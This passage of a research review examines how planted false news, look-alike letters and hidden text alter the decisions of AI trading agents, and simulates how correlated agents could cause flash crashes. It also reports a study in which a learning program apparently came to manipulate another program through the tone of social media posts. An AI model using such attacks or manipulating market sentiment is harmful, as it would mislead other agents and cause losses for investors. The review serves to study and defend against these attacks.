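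| Liu and colleagues | An agent with a memory, trading Bitcoin | Small changes to real news, and to the agent's own prompt | 27% changed | 22.3% instead of 23.5% over 60 days |
| Yan and colleagues | An agent that chooses its own tools | Invented news and social media posts | No figure | 5.3% instead of 11.6% over a month |
| Rizvani and colleagues | A program that combines price forecasts with news sentiment | Invisible changes to headlines on one day | 67–99% of altered headlines misread | About 3.5 percentage points lower on average |
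| Byrd | A fixed rule that follows the sentiment of posts | Posts by a rival trading program | No figure | Losses 14% larger |

One reason for the gap between the first two rows is how bold the lies were. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, made small changes to real Bitcoin news, such as a different cause or figure, and kept only versions that stayed close to the original and got past a detector. Such changes give an agent less reason to trade than news of an arrest does. On average, 69% of the items the agent retrieved were false, yet its decision changed on only 16 of 60 days. (The survey by Ren and colleagues describes the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent, but Liu and colleagues' formula measures the share of retrieved items that were fake.) Part of the attack altered the agent's own prompt to make it overconfident or afraid of losses, which someone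 who can only post online couldn't do. Without that part, the attack changed the agent's decision on 14 days.

The Bitcoin prices came from March and April 2023, and models can memorize past prices as well as past hoaxes. Ren and colleagues describe one study in which models recalled exact index levels and returns from before their training data ended, but none from after. A model that has memorized Bitcoin's rise that spring may ignore false bad news that would affect its trades in a live market. Tests on old data may therefore understate how often false news works.

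Changing a trade is also much easier than causing a predictable loss. In the October study, Wang and Saxena fed false items to their agent repeatedly over two months of real prices for six stocks. False bad news cost the account an average of $309, but false good news left it $1,309 better off than without the attack, because prices mostly rose. A single stock supplied more than 60% of that gain. Each false good report still led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, so the owner had taken a large risk without knowing it. Liu and colleagues also found that three other attack methods, which they tried for comparison, raised an agent's return from 23.5% to between 40% and 53%.

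Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, found a larger cost. Their agent started October with $5,000 and could choose among about 100 stocks. It earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news, and 5.26% when they replaced the news on some stocks with fabrications. False news therefore cost it about $317 compared with real news and about $128 compared with no news. But the test covered only one month, and the agent at one point had 80% of its money in a single stock. If the 30% volatility they report with real news is an annual figure, as is usual, returns would typically vary by about 9 percentage points from month to month, which is more than the 6-point difference between the two news runs. Both runs used the same prices, though, which removes some of the noise.

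A second type of agent in the same study, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but they don't report what it earned without false news. It kept only 27% of its money invested on average, against 69% for the other agent. That alone would limit the damage, even if the agent treated the false stories as true.

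The highest error rates come from a simpler program. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) used FinBERT, a small language model that scores the sentiment of financial text. Replacing letters in a company's name with look-alikes from other alphabets stopped the program from linking the headline to the right stock 99% of the time. Hidden text reversed the sentiment 67% of the time. Yet an attack on one day in 14 months lowered the annual return by only about 3.5 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 at most, because it was so brief and the sentiment score was just one of two signals the system used. The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have noticed the attack.

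In all these studies, a researcher decided to deceive the agent. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether a program could learn to deceive by itself. One program learned by trial and error which actions increased its wealth, and nobody told it to mislead anyone. It could trade and set the tone of social media posts that a language model wrote for it. A second program read the posts and traded on their sentiment. The first program's average daily profit rose by about 50% once it could post, from about $533 to about $803.

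Byrd concludes that the first program learned to manipulate the second, but the amounts make this uncertain. The second program lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, less than a hundredth of the first one's $270 gain. False posts could still have been profitable if the second program's orders moved the price and the first one profited from everyone else in the market. But the gain could also be chance. Profits varied by almost $1,900 from trial to trial, which, with 180 trials in each condition, gives the gain a standard error of about $200 by a simple calculation. Comparing the same stock on the same day might give a clearer answer. Byrd also measured these profits on the same data the program had trained on, where it did far better than on new data.

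### Larger models and more data

Using a larger model helps against some false information. When Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest texts on GPT-4o instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 65% to 44%. Fake indicator panels and fake agreement among several sources stopped working entirely, probably because the larger model compared them with the real figures in its prompt. Invented facts still worked 93% of the time. The prices and indicators in the prompt could not show whether a reported event, such as an arrest, had happened.

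GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before answering, did no better overall, with 45% of its decisions changed. When it had planned to hold, the two invented facts never changed its decision. On three other stocks, the same reports changed its decision in anywhere from a third of runs to all of them. Fake indicator panels, which had failed on GPT-4o, changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions.

The 45% figure for GPT-5 could be too high or too low. Users can't turn down the randomness of GPT-5's answers, so Wang and Saxena used the most common of three answers as the baseline. They checked for random changes using GPT-4o-mini, not GPT-5, so some of the 45% may be decisions that would have changed anyway. But the false items carried the adversarial label, which could have lowered the rate.

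Giving an agent more market data is another partial defence. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. The number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 out of 60, but this is weak evidence because the test covered so few days. The method also works only when a false story conflicts with recent prices, and a story about something that has just happened usually doesn't conflict with them.

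### Filters that read only the text

A text filter inspects each news item before the agent reads it and blocks the suspicious ones. This should work well against the tricks Rizvani and colleagues used, because ordinary software can detect hidden text and letters from the wrong alphabet. A plainly written lie contains nothing like this to detect, and the named source and urgency that made Wang and Saxena's false reports work are also normal in real breaking news.

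Suppose an agent receives 1,000 urgent, well-sourced reports in a year and 10 of them are false. A filter that can't distinguish true reports from false ones has to block 90% of them all to stop nine of the false ones, and so blocks 891 true reports. A much better filter might stop the same nine while blocking only 5% of the true reports, but that is still about 50, or more than five for every false report it stops. The blocked true reports would include many that the customer most wanted the agent to act on. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend comparing defences by the attack success rate that remains at a fixed rate of false alarms.

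They didn't report testing a filter, so this is an argument rather than a measurement. The argument is also weaker for whole articles than for headlines. In the research that University of Colorado Boulder describes, 88% of genuine investment articles focused on accounting, and the fakes were less likely to contain as much verifiable detail. But attackers can use filters too. Before giving a story to the agent, Liu and colleagues discarded any version that their detector flagged, and anyone planting a story could do the same with a commercial detector.

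### Teams of agents

A team of agents can also check a story, because one agent can review another's conclusions. Wang and Saxena compared three kinds of team with a single agent on eight stocks, with 200 runs for each team. In the most successful team, three analysts separately studied the company, the price chart and market sentiment. A fourth agent combined their findings and passed a summary to a trader. False items changed 9% of this team's decisions, compared with 75% of the single agent's. They changed 28% of decisions in a simple chain of a news analyst, a risk evaluator and a trader.

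Debate gave almost no protection. The rate was 74% when three analysts discussed their views over two rounds before the trader decided. The analysts had all read the same false item, so their discussion produced agreement but no new evidence, and the trader acted on that agreement. The gap is wider when the baseline is each team's own decision without false news, with rates of 10% for the aggregator and 84% for debate.

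The aggregator did not remove the false story, which still appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run, but the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing. The trader might also do nothing after a true report. Wang and Saxena did not include important true news in this comparison, and the ordinary news they used led to trades in only one stock in eight. A team that ignored all news would also have scored close to 0%. Until someone repeats the test with true reports, the 9% could reflect good judgement or general inactivity.

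The September experiments give another reason for doubt. Wang and Saxena gave DeepSeek and Luna a prompt imitating a team, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager who urged the trader to protect capital. When shown a false headline, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. These agents already owned shares, whereas the teams in the October tests were apparently deciding whether to open a position. A cautious agent with no shares does nothing, but a cautious owner who has just read about an accounting investigation can decide to sell everything. A cautious team may therefore be good at preventing foolish purchases but not panic sales. However, the September experiments used a single prompt to imitate a team, so a real aggregator might do better.

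Teams also have more places to attack. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* describes experiments on six technology stocks in which attacks on analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers all succeeded and spread through the team. In similar work covered by Ren and colleagues' survey, attackers who took over the risk manager's instructions reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. Changing an agent's instructions is harder than posting a false story. These results don't contradict the 9%, but they mean an owner who adds an aggregator also has to protect it.

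### Missing tests

All the agents in these experiments had little or no honest evidence against the false story. In reality, a false report about a large company is soon denied, and an agent with a search tool could look for the denial, though for a small company there may be none to find. Wang and Saxena propose testing contradictory reports about the same company in future work. Yan and colleagues' agent could choose its own sources, but they had put the false stories into both its news and its social media feeds, so more searching would have found more false stories. Luna's 307 requests for confirmation suggest that some models would use a search tool sensibly if they had one.

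The tests also cover a narrow range of models. Most of the October results come from a small model that was already two years old, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. The September models are much newer but belong to the fast, inexpensive class. No public test of planted news seems to cover the flagship models that AI companies released in late 2026. Those models are far more capable, but the uneven results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 make it hard to guess how they would do. Even a more capable model can't determine whether an arrest happened if the prompt contains no evidence, though it might recognise that and wait.

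The results for inexpensive models still matter, because many private customers will use them. The free model in Robinhood's app, GPT-Luna, appears to belong to the same family as the one that sold in response to an unsourced report in 77% of cases. Robinhood's version has different instructions and data, and by default it asks the customer before trading, so the 77% figure doesn't directly apply to it. A more informative test would use a broker's actual agent, with its search tools switched on, and include false reports that other outlets contradict, false reports that nobody has answered yet, and true reports written in the same style.

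## Estimating how alike many AI agents and advisors react

When one AI agent sells because of a false story, its owner may lose money, but the market barely moves. A price falls steeply only if many agents sell within a short period. The danger is correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at the same time because they share models, prompts or news feeds. Tests on one agent can't show how likely this is. Suppose false stories fool each of two models half the time. Half of all false stories will make both sell if the same stories fool both, but only a quarter will if their mistakes are unrelated.

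### Four reasons agents act alike

Two agents may run on the same model and so have the same blind spots. Different models may also have similar training, since AI companies use much of the same text and refine their models in similar ways. Even agents with very different models may read the same news feed or follow the same rules and prompts, perhaps because their owners copied a popular design.

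| Source of similarity | Example | Effect of using different providers |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Many customers pick the free model in a broker's app | Weaker, because fewer agents share a model |
| Similar training | Models from two companies have learned from the same websites | Remains |
| Same news feed | A false post reaches every subscriber | Remains |
| Same rules or prompts | Many agents sell after a 15% loss | Remains |

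Agents that share a model also change at the same time. Ren and colleagues point out that companies update the models they host, so a firm may not be running the version it tested. An update that made a model easier to deceive would affect every agent using it, even if their owners changed nothing.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, offer a way to separate some of these sources. They set aside the part of an agent's trading that pushes a price towards its true value. The rest varies for three reasons: influences shared by agents on the same family of models (with variance A), influences shared by all agents (P), and influences unique to each agent (U). The correlation between two agents is then:

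Same family: (A + P) / (A + P + U)

Different families: P / (A + P + U)

In a made-up case where A is 30, P is 40 and U is 30, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.4. Using different providers removes A but not P. These formulas assume that model families share no training effects. If they do share some, those effects belong in P, and using different providers helps less.

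### Counting independent agents

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, ρ is the average correlation between pairs of them, and N_eff is the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much. N_eff equals N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. The formula follows from the fact that the average of N independent errors has 1/N of the variance of a single error, while averaging does not reduce any part that the errors share.

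If ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then ρ is about 0.68, because 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) is about 1.4. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here. This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement.

Real pairs differ in how correlated they are, but the formula can still be a good approximation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that judged short texts. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and the first five alone to 1.96. Smaller panels drawn from the same nine models also followed the formula closely.

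Even a weak correlation between agents' orders matters when there are many agents. Robinhood has more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents. If the correlation between their orders were only 0.01, they would behave like about 100 independent agents. Suppose each account placed one $1,000 order, equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. Total purchases and sales would typically differ by about $390,000 if the orders were independent, and by about $15 million if the correlation were 0.01.

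### Correlations in forecasts and stock picks

Most measurements of how alike models are come from forecasting, not from reactions to false news. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left the result almost unchanged.

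Some of this correlation comes from the events, because all forecasters are wrong about the same surprises. Three forecasters who answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight. The human figures include this effect too, so the difference between people and models is still informative.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared models' squared errors on events that took place after their training data ended. The average correlation was 0.75 among four Claude models, 0.56 between two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models, so sharing a provider made a clear difference for Claude and almost none for Qwen. Across all pairs, the correlation was 0.62 for these new events and 0.42 for events before the training data ended. A planted story is always new, so tests on old events may make models look more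 independent than they would be in a live market.

The highest correlation comes from actual stock picks. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded separate daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three rated a stock Buy or Sell, they unanimously chose Buy 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen over the previous month. The correlation between models in whether their calls turned out right about a month later was 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 independent models. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for equally accurate but independent models.

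The 0.96 overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Any three advisors who nearly always say "Buy" will be right and wrong on the same days, whatever their reasons. Zhang's comparison also leaves out days when a model recommended "Hold". DeepSeek made 205 Sell calls, but Zhang's totals imply that on at least 170 of those occasions another model made no Buy or Sell call. The calculation therefore omits much of the disagreement.

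Other models also lean towards optimism. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each predicted gains in 69–70% of cases, while only 51% of actual returns were positive. This doesn't show that they favoured the same stocks, because two models that each predicted gains at random 70% of the time would agree in only 58% of cases. If agents do buy the same stocks, a later false story about one of those companies will reach shareholders who use many AI providers.

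Models don't always reach similar conclusions from the same information. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had models forecast company earnings and ranked the results against human analysts' forecasts. The models' average ranks ran from the 37th to the 49th percentile. When all the models started from a common reference figure, the range widened to the 30th through 75th percentiles, evidently because each model adjusted that figure differently. But these ranks are averages across many companies, so the models could still have made their largest mistakes on the same companies.

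Ross and colleagues tested trading decisions more directly by giving seven models 64 scenarios that varied in mispricing, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's orders that mispricing explained and compared the rest. About half of the remaining variance was common to the models, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.48. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues argue that using more providers would not remove the main cause of similar behaviour.

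That conclusion needs more evidence. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. A test with three such pairs could easily miss an effect like the one among Claude models. The link with capability may also arise because weaker models give more erratic answers, and random variation lowers correlation. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces this variation but may not eliminate it.

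The table lists these measurements. The last column, calculated as 1/ρ, gives the largest number of independent agents that a group of similar agents could be equivalent to, however large the group.

| Source | Task | Correlation (ρ) | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Stock calls by models from three companies | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts by models from three companies | 0.77 | 1.3 |
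| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Forecasts by four Claude models | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Forecasts by Claude and Qwen models | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Ross and colleagues | Trading decisions by seven models | About 0.48 | 2.1 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Judgements of short texts by nine models | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be averaged. For planted content, the most useful correlation would come from giving many agents the same false stories and recording which stories made each agent sell.

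### Making the same mistake without copying

In economics, herding usually means copying other traders despite having information that points the other way. The main evidence against AI herding comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), in which the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied mostly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by traders copying one another. However, the models did follow the crowd when they were instructed to maximise profit and copying was the profitable choice.

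This result is compatible with high correlations between models. Each trader in the experiment had a separate clue, so traders who trusted their own clues made different decisions. A false news post gives everyone the same clue, so if 1,000 agents each read that a chief executive has been arrested, they can all sell without knowing about one another. Ignoring the crowd could make this worse, because agents would miss a sign that other traders don't believe the news, such as a price that barely moves after a shocking report.

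On the other hand, an agent that ignores other traders won't join a sell-off later just because the price is falling. The evidence is mixed on whether language models ignore falling prices. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders in a simulated auction expected recent price trends to continue. In Wang and Saxena's tests, DeepSeek usually sold a losing position after a sharp price drop, even without a headline. These agents reacted to the price rather than to named traders, but the effect on the market is much the same.

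A November 2026 experiment shows agents acting alike in a game that rewards being different. Chong, Khor and Ismady (*Crowded at the Frontier*, 2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose side A or B. Those on the less crowded side gained a point and the others lost one. Each agent knew which side had won the last three rounds and its own results, but not the others' current choices. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

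The Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, while the Pro agents' choices had correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups. When all 11 agents used Pro, the correlation was 0.16, making them equivalent to about four independent agents. They lost an average of 0.40 points per round, whereas agents that flipped coins would have lost about 0.25. The stronger model did worse than chance when every agent used it, apparently because many copies reasoned their way to the same side.

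A single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents scored 0.11 points per round more than they did, but six Pro agents scored 0.33 points less than the five Flash-Lite agents in their group. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. This reduced the correlation among Pro agents in two of three mixed groups, but it didn't restore their advantage, and few choices seemed to follow the number.

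This was a small pilot, with one to three runs for each combination and one pair of models from the same company. The lone Pro agent's advantage could easily be chance. All agents also had the same prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a shared model and shared instructions. It shows that copying isn't necessary for a crowd to form, but neither 0.16 nor 0.25 is an estimate for agents reading news.

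### Traders that read the same misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which every AI trader read the same false commentary. The market had one asset, whose true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The AI traders saw the current price, recent prices, their own holdings and an approximate signal of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved up or down in proportion to the average net order:

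new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) / N

Here δ is the price impact.

When commentary was mixed and ordinary, AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price toward that value. Acting alike helped because they were all correcting the same pricing mistake.

Ross and colleagues then replaced the ordinary commentary with eight comments per round, all claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high. The gap between the price and the true value grew with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models.

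A typical hoax would probably have a smaller effect. The comments were unanimous, appeared every round, and combined false evidence with instructions to trade on the lower estimate. Nobody denied them, and in the worst case there were no human traders to disagree. Each set-up ran only three times. Each market also used only one family of models, so the experiment didn't measure how much of the damage a mixture of models would prevent. The formula predicts that a mixture would help little, because false commentary that everyone reads increases P, the part that different families share.

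### AI advisors and automatic selling

Many AI advisors could apply the same risk rules to their clients' savings. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated what happens when they do. The simulated clients hold 20 large US stocks and cash, and each client's advisor forms an opinion about the stocks. Part of that opinion is common to all AI providers, part to clients of the same provider, and part is personal. The average correlation between two clients' opinions is:

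ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c)H]

Here h is the personal share of the variation, c is the share of the rest that all providers have in common, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli set h at 0.4, took c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' experiment, and calculated H = 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had about 80% of usage. These values give a correlation of 0.49, so the opinions of even millions of clients would count for only about as much as those of two independent investors. If every client used a different provider, H would be 0 and the equivalent number of independent investors would rise to about 3.5.

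Besides opinions, the simulation includes automatic trading rules. Half of the clients have a volatility rule, which cuts their holdings when prices start to swing more widely. About 30% have a loss rule, which halves their holdings after a 15% loss and restores them once half the loss is recovered. The software checks these rules every day and trades immediately when one is triggered. Clients also talk to their advisors more after large market moves, which leads to more trading at those times.

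Kohli measured the five-day fall in the market caused by the advisors' own trading, and reported the size that only the worst 1% of five-day periods exceeded. This fall was 0.62% when AI advisors managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Another set of runs, apparently with the same settings, gave 1.95% at the 5% share, so the exact sizes are uncertain. AI advisors caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated service that used the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, with the reviews spread over different days.

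Spreading clients across ten equal providers changed the size of these falls by +0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. This is because an advisor that dislikes one company mostly moves money from its shares into others, so the market as a whole loses little. The automatic rules do sell everything at once, but they respond to the same market prices whichever provider the client uses.

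Desynchronising the rules worked much better. Giving clients different thresholds and different ways of measuring volatility reduced the falls by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced them by 24%. Together with a limit on the advisors' total daily trading, these changes reduced the falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Varying clients' settings worked best when volatility triggered the selling, and spreading out sales worked best when losses did. Adding random noise to advisors' opinions to make them less alike made clients trade far more and, at its strongest, made the falls 12% larger.

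Kohli also proposes a fragility index for estimating this danger from total trading, without anyone seeing individual clients' accounts:

index = 10,000 × Yσ√s / (1 − k)

Y is a measure of price impact, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is how much the advisors' total net orders vary from day to day, as a share of normal trading volume. The feedback term k is an estimate of how strongly the advisors' sales lead to more sales. The index grows with the square root of s, so quadrupling s doubles the index. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 also doubles it.

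Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with different settings. The index, calculated from the first half of each economy's history, explained 56% of the differences in how large the falls were in the second half. The advisors' share of the market explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none. Leaving out k, the complicated part of the index, made no difference to the accuracy. The test also favoured the index, because the simulated economies use the same rule for how orders move prices.

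### When different providers help

Kohli's result about providers applies to ordinary market falls. When false information spreads, using different providers protects against a weakness in one company's model or data, but not against a false story that everyone reads. In one test, every advisor became too pessimistic for five days, as might happen after a widely read false report. The market fell about 1.22% more than it otherwise would have with today's mix of providers, and 1.28% more with ten equal providers. In another test, only one provider's clients received the misinformation. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it had 10%.

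Desynchronised rules helped in the first test too, reducing the fall from 1.22% to 0.64%. They stop some of the automatic selling that follows the story, but they don't make anyone less likely to believe it.

Single stocks are a more likely target for planted content than the whole market. Kohli recommends using diverse models to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but this helped only a little in the simulations. Ten equal providers reduced price moves between stocks by about 5% when advisors acted strongly on their opinions. When advisors acted more cautiously, the reduction was about 1%, which could be due to chance. Making advice more personal reduced these moves by 10–15%.

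The simulation has other important limits. The advisors are simple formulas, not language models, and the market contains only large stocks. It also moves in daily steps, so it can't reproduce a crash that lasts five minutes. The smallest share of the market tested, 1%, is far more than the known agents control. Even at the S&P 500's 2013 value of about $14.6 trillion, 1% would be $146 billion, compared with about $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts. People who follow a chatbot's advice by hand could add much more money, but they wouldn't all have automatic selling rules.

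A model's provider is also a poor guide to how different the model is. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest models' forecasts were tightly correlated, while those of Grok 4 and a specially trained version of an OpenAI open model differed more from the rest. Wang and Saxena's planted headlines likewise worked on models from three companies. Two models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only 1.13 independent ones, so an investor who asks a second AI model about an alarming story gets little corroboration, especially if both models have read the same post.

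### Speculators that exploit trend-followers

Synchronised selling could also attract traders who profit from it without publishing anything false. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes simulations in which AI speculators trade alongside trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Without communicating, the speculators learned by trial and error to push a price up or down together, wait for the trend-followers to push it further, and then reverse their trades at a profit. Goldstein (2026), who worked on the research with Dou, reports that this made markets more fragile and volatile.

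These speculators were reinforcement-learning programs designed to plan ahead, not language models, and they learned the strategy in a simulated market with strong trend-following. This work provides no evidence that real trading firms do the same. But an AI advisor that sells after losses is a trend-follower when prices fall, whatever model it runs on. If thousands of clients have the same loss rule, a speculator only needs to push the price down to the level where the rule triggers selling.

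## Calculating when correlated selling becomes a crash, and which safeguards stop it

Agents that react alike can crash a stock only if enough of them hold it and they sell faster than other traders buy. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena estimated how many agents that takes by having hundreds of agents in a simulated market copy the recorded decisions of Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini. They also added safeguards one at a time to see which prevented a crash. The market's rules are simple enough that anyone can check the main results with a calculator.

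### The rules of the simulated market

The market has one stock, whose true value stays at $100, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. Each second, the price moves as follows:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The random noise is typically about one cent. The price impact, λ, starts at $0.0004 per share, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. If the price has swung widely over the past minute, λ rises to as much as five times its starting level, at which point the same sale lowers the price by 60 cents. The model includes this increase because liquidity thinned as volatility rose in the 2010 crash.

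Value traders push the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below $100 and selling at the same rate when it is above.

Each AI agent manages 300 shares, initially worth $30,000, for one private investor. It makes a decision every 240 seconds, and the agents' turns are staggered. Wang and Saxena chose 240 seconds because TradingAgents, the most popular of the designs they reviewed, took at least that long per decision in its fastest configuration. At each turn, an agent buys, sells or holds with the same probabilities as the real model in a similar situation. An agent that sells puts its whole position into one order, as the models usually did.

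Ten minutes into the hour, Wang and Saxena introduce one of three shocks:

- **False headline:** a report that the SEC is investigating the company reaches each agent with probability 14/15, because 14 of the 15 designs they reviewed read news. The report alone lowers the price by 0.1%.
- **Moderate sale:** a seller with no false news behind it sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes.
- **Large sale:** a seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which produces a fall about as deep as the one in 2010.

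### Checking the price falls by hand

When someone sells steadily, the price drops until the value traders are buying as fast as the seller is selling. They buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price falls, so the fall in dollars is the shares sold per second divided by 80. On a $100 stock, this is also the percentage fall. In the last row of the table, 400 agents own 120,000 shares, and the 14/15 of them that read the headline sell 112,000 shares within one decision cycle.

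| Event | Selling rate | Calculated fall | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate sale, no agents | 120,000 / 600 = 200 a second | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Large sale, no agents | 220,000 / 300 = 733 a second | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| False headline, 400 DeepSeek agents | 112,000 / 240 = 467 a second | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The calculation is almost exact for the two steady sales but nearly four points too low for the agents. It assumes they sell continuously, while in the simulation they sell in blocks of 300 shares. If three agents sell within a second or two in a volatile market, the price drops by up to $1.80 before the value traders can make much difference. Wang and Saxena report the lowest price of the hour, which depends on the worst such cluster.

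When liquidity thins, each lump of selling lowers the price more. Thinning doesn't deepen a steady fall, because a higher λ also increases the effect of value traders' purchases. This is consistent with Wang and Saxena's results, in which the large sale lowers the price by 9.2% with or without thinning.

A rough formula gives the size of the swings that the lumps cause, assuming that orders arrive at random moments:

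standard deviation = √(r × λ × q² / 160)

Here r is orders per second, q is shares per order, and 160 is twice the value traders' 80 shares. For 400 agents, r is about 1.56, which gives swings of about $0.59 at the starting price impact and $1.32 at five times that impact. Over four minutes, the lowest price is likely to be two or three standard deviations below the average. With the larger swings, the price would fall by $8.50 to $9.80, which fits the reported 9.6%.

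### How many agents cause a crash

Wang and Saxena count any fall of at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash, and they ran each setting 50 times. The false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. The results for Luna and Gemini were within 8 percentage points of these.

The number of agents needed for a crash when selling is perfectly smooth is:

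N = v × d × T / (q × p)

v is the 80 shares a second that value traders buy per dollar, d is the $5 fall, T is the 240 seconds over which orders arrive, q is the 300 shares per agent, and p is the 14/15 of agents that sell. This gives about 343 agents. With fewer than that, a crash depends on orders bunching together. When each of 200 agents split its sale into two orders, only 13% to 17% of runs crashed, and with four orders none did. Splitting made no difference with 400 agents, which crashed the market every time.

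In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed near $100 for four minutes after the headline, apparently because each order took a full decision cycle to arrive. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. In 2013, the first correction of the AP tweet came 132 seconds after it was posted. Agents this slow would have sent their sell orders after the correction, unless something made them check the news again first.

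The crash left the investors who owned the agents 5.2% behind someone who had kept the shares, or about $1,560 each, in runs with 400 agents, and 10.5% behind in runs with 800. In runs with 400 DeepSeek agents, 63% of the investors' shares sold for at least 5% less than they were worth. These results support the prediction that losses fall on people who trade between the false report and the recovery, although the simulation makes a recovery certain by keeping the true value at $100.

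The real hoaxes gave similar results when the models treated them as true. After the fake Emulex press release, 200 agents running any of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs. After the AP tweet or the Pentagon report, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed it every time, but a market of Luna agents barely moved because Luna's responses had requested confirmation.

The agents' decisions in these runs came from a table of recorded answers. To check whether this shortcut affected the results, Wang and Saxena had Luna make a fresh decision for every agent in the ten minutes after the headline, using the simulated prices at that moment. This took about 10,000 separate calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with the recorded answers.

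### Crashes without false news

Agents that sell when prices fall can turn an ordinary sale into a crash. On its own, the moderate sale lowered the price by 2.6%, but with 300 DeepSeek agents in the market it caused a flash crash in 94% of runs. With 800, the price fell by at least 10% in 98% of runs. Gemini agents did some buying as the price fell, so it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92% of runs. Adding Luna agents, which didn't trade on price changes alone, made no difference.

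The fall caused by the large sale also grew, from 9.2% to 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and to 23.7% with 800. These runs contained no false information, so checking the news more carefully would not have helped.

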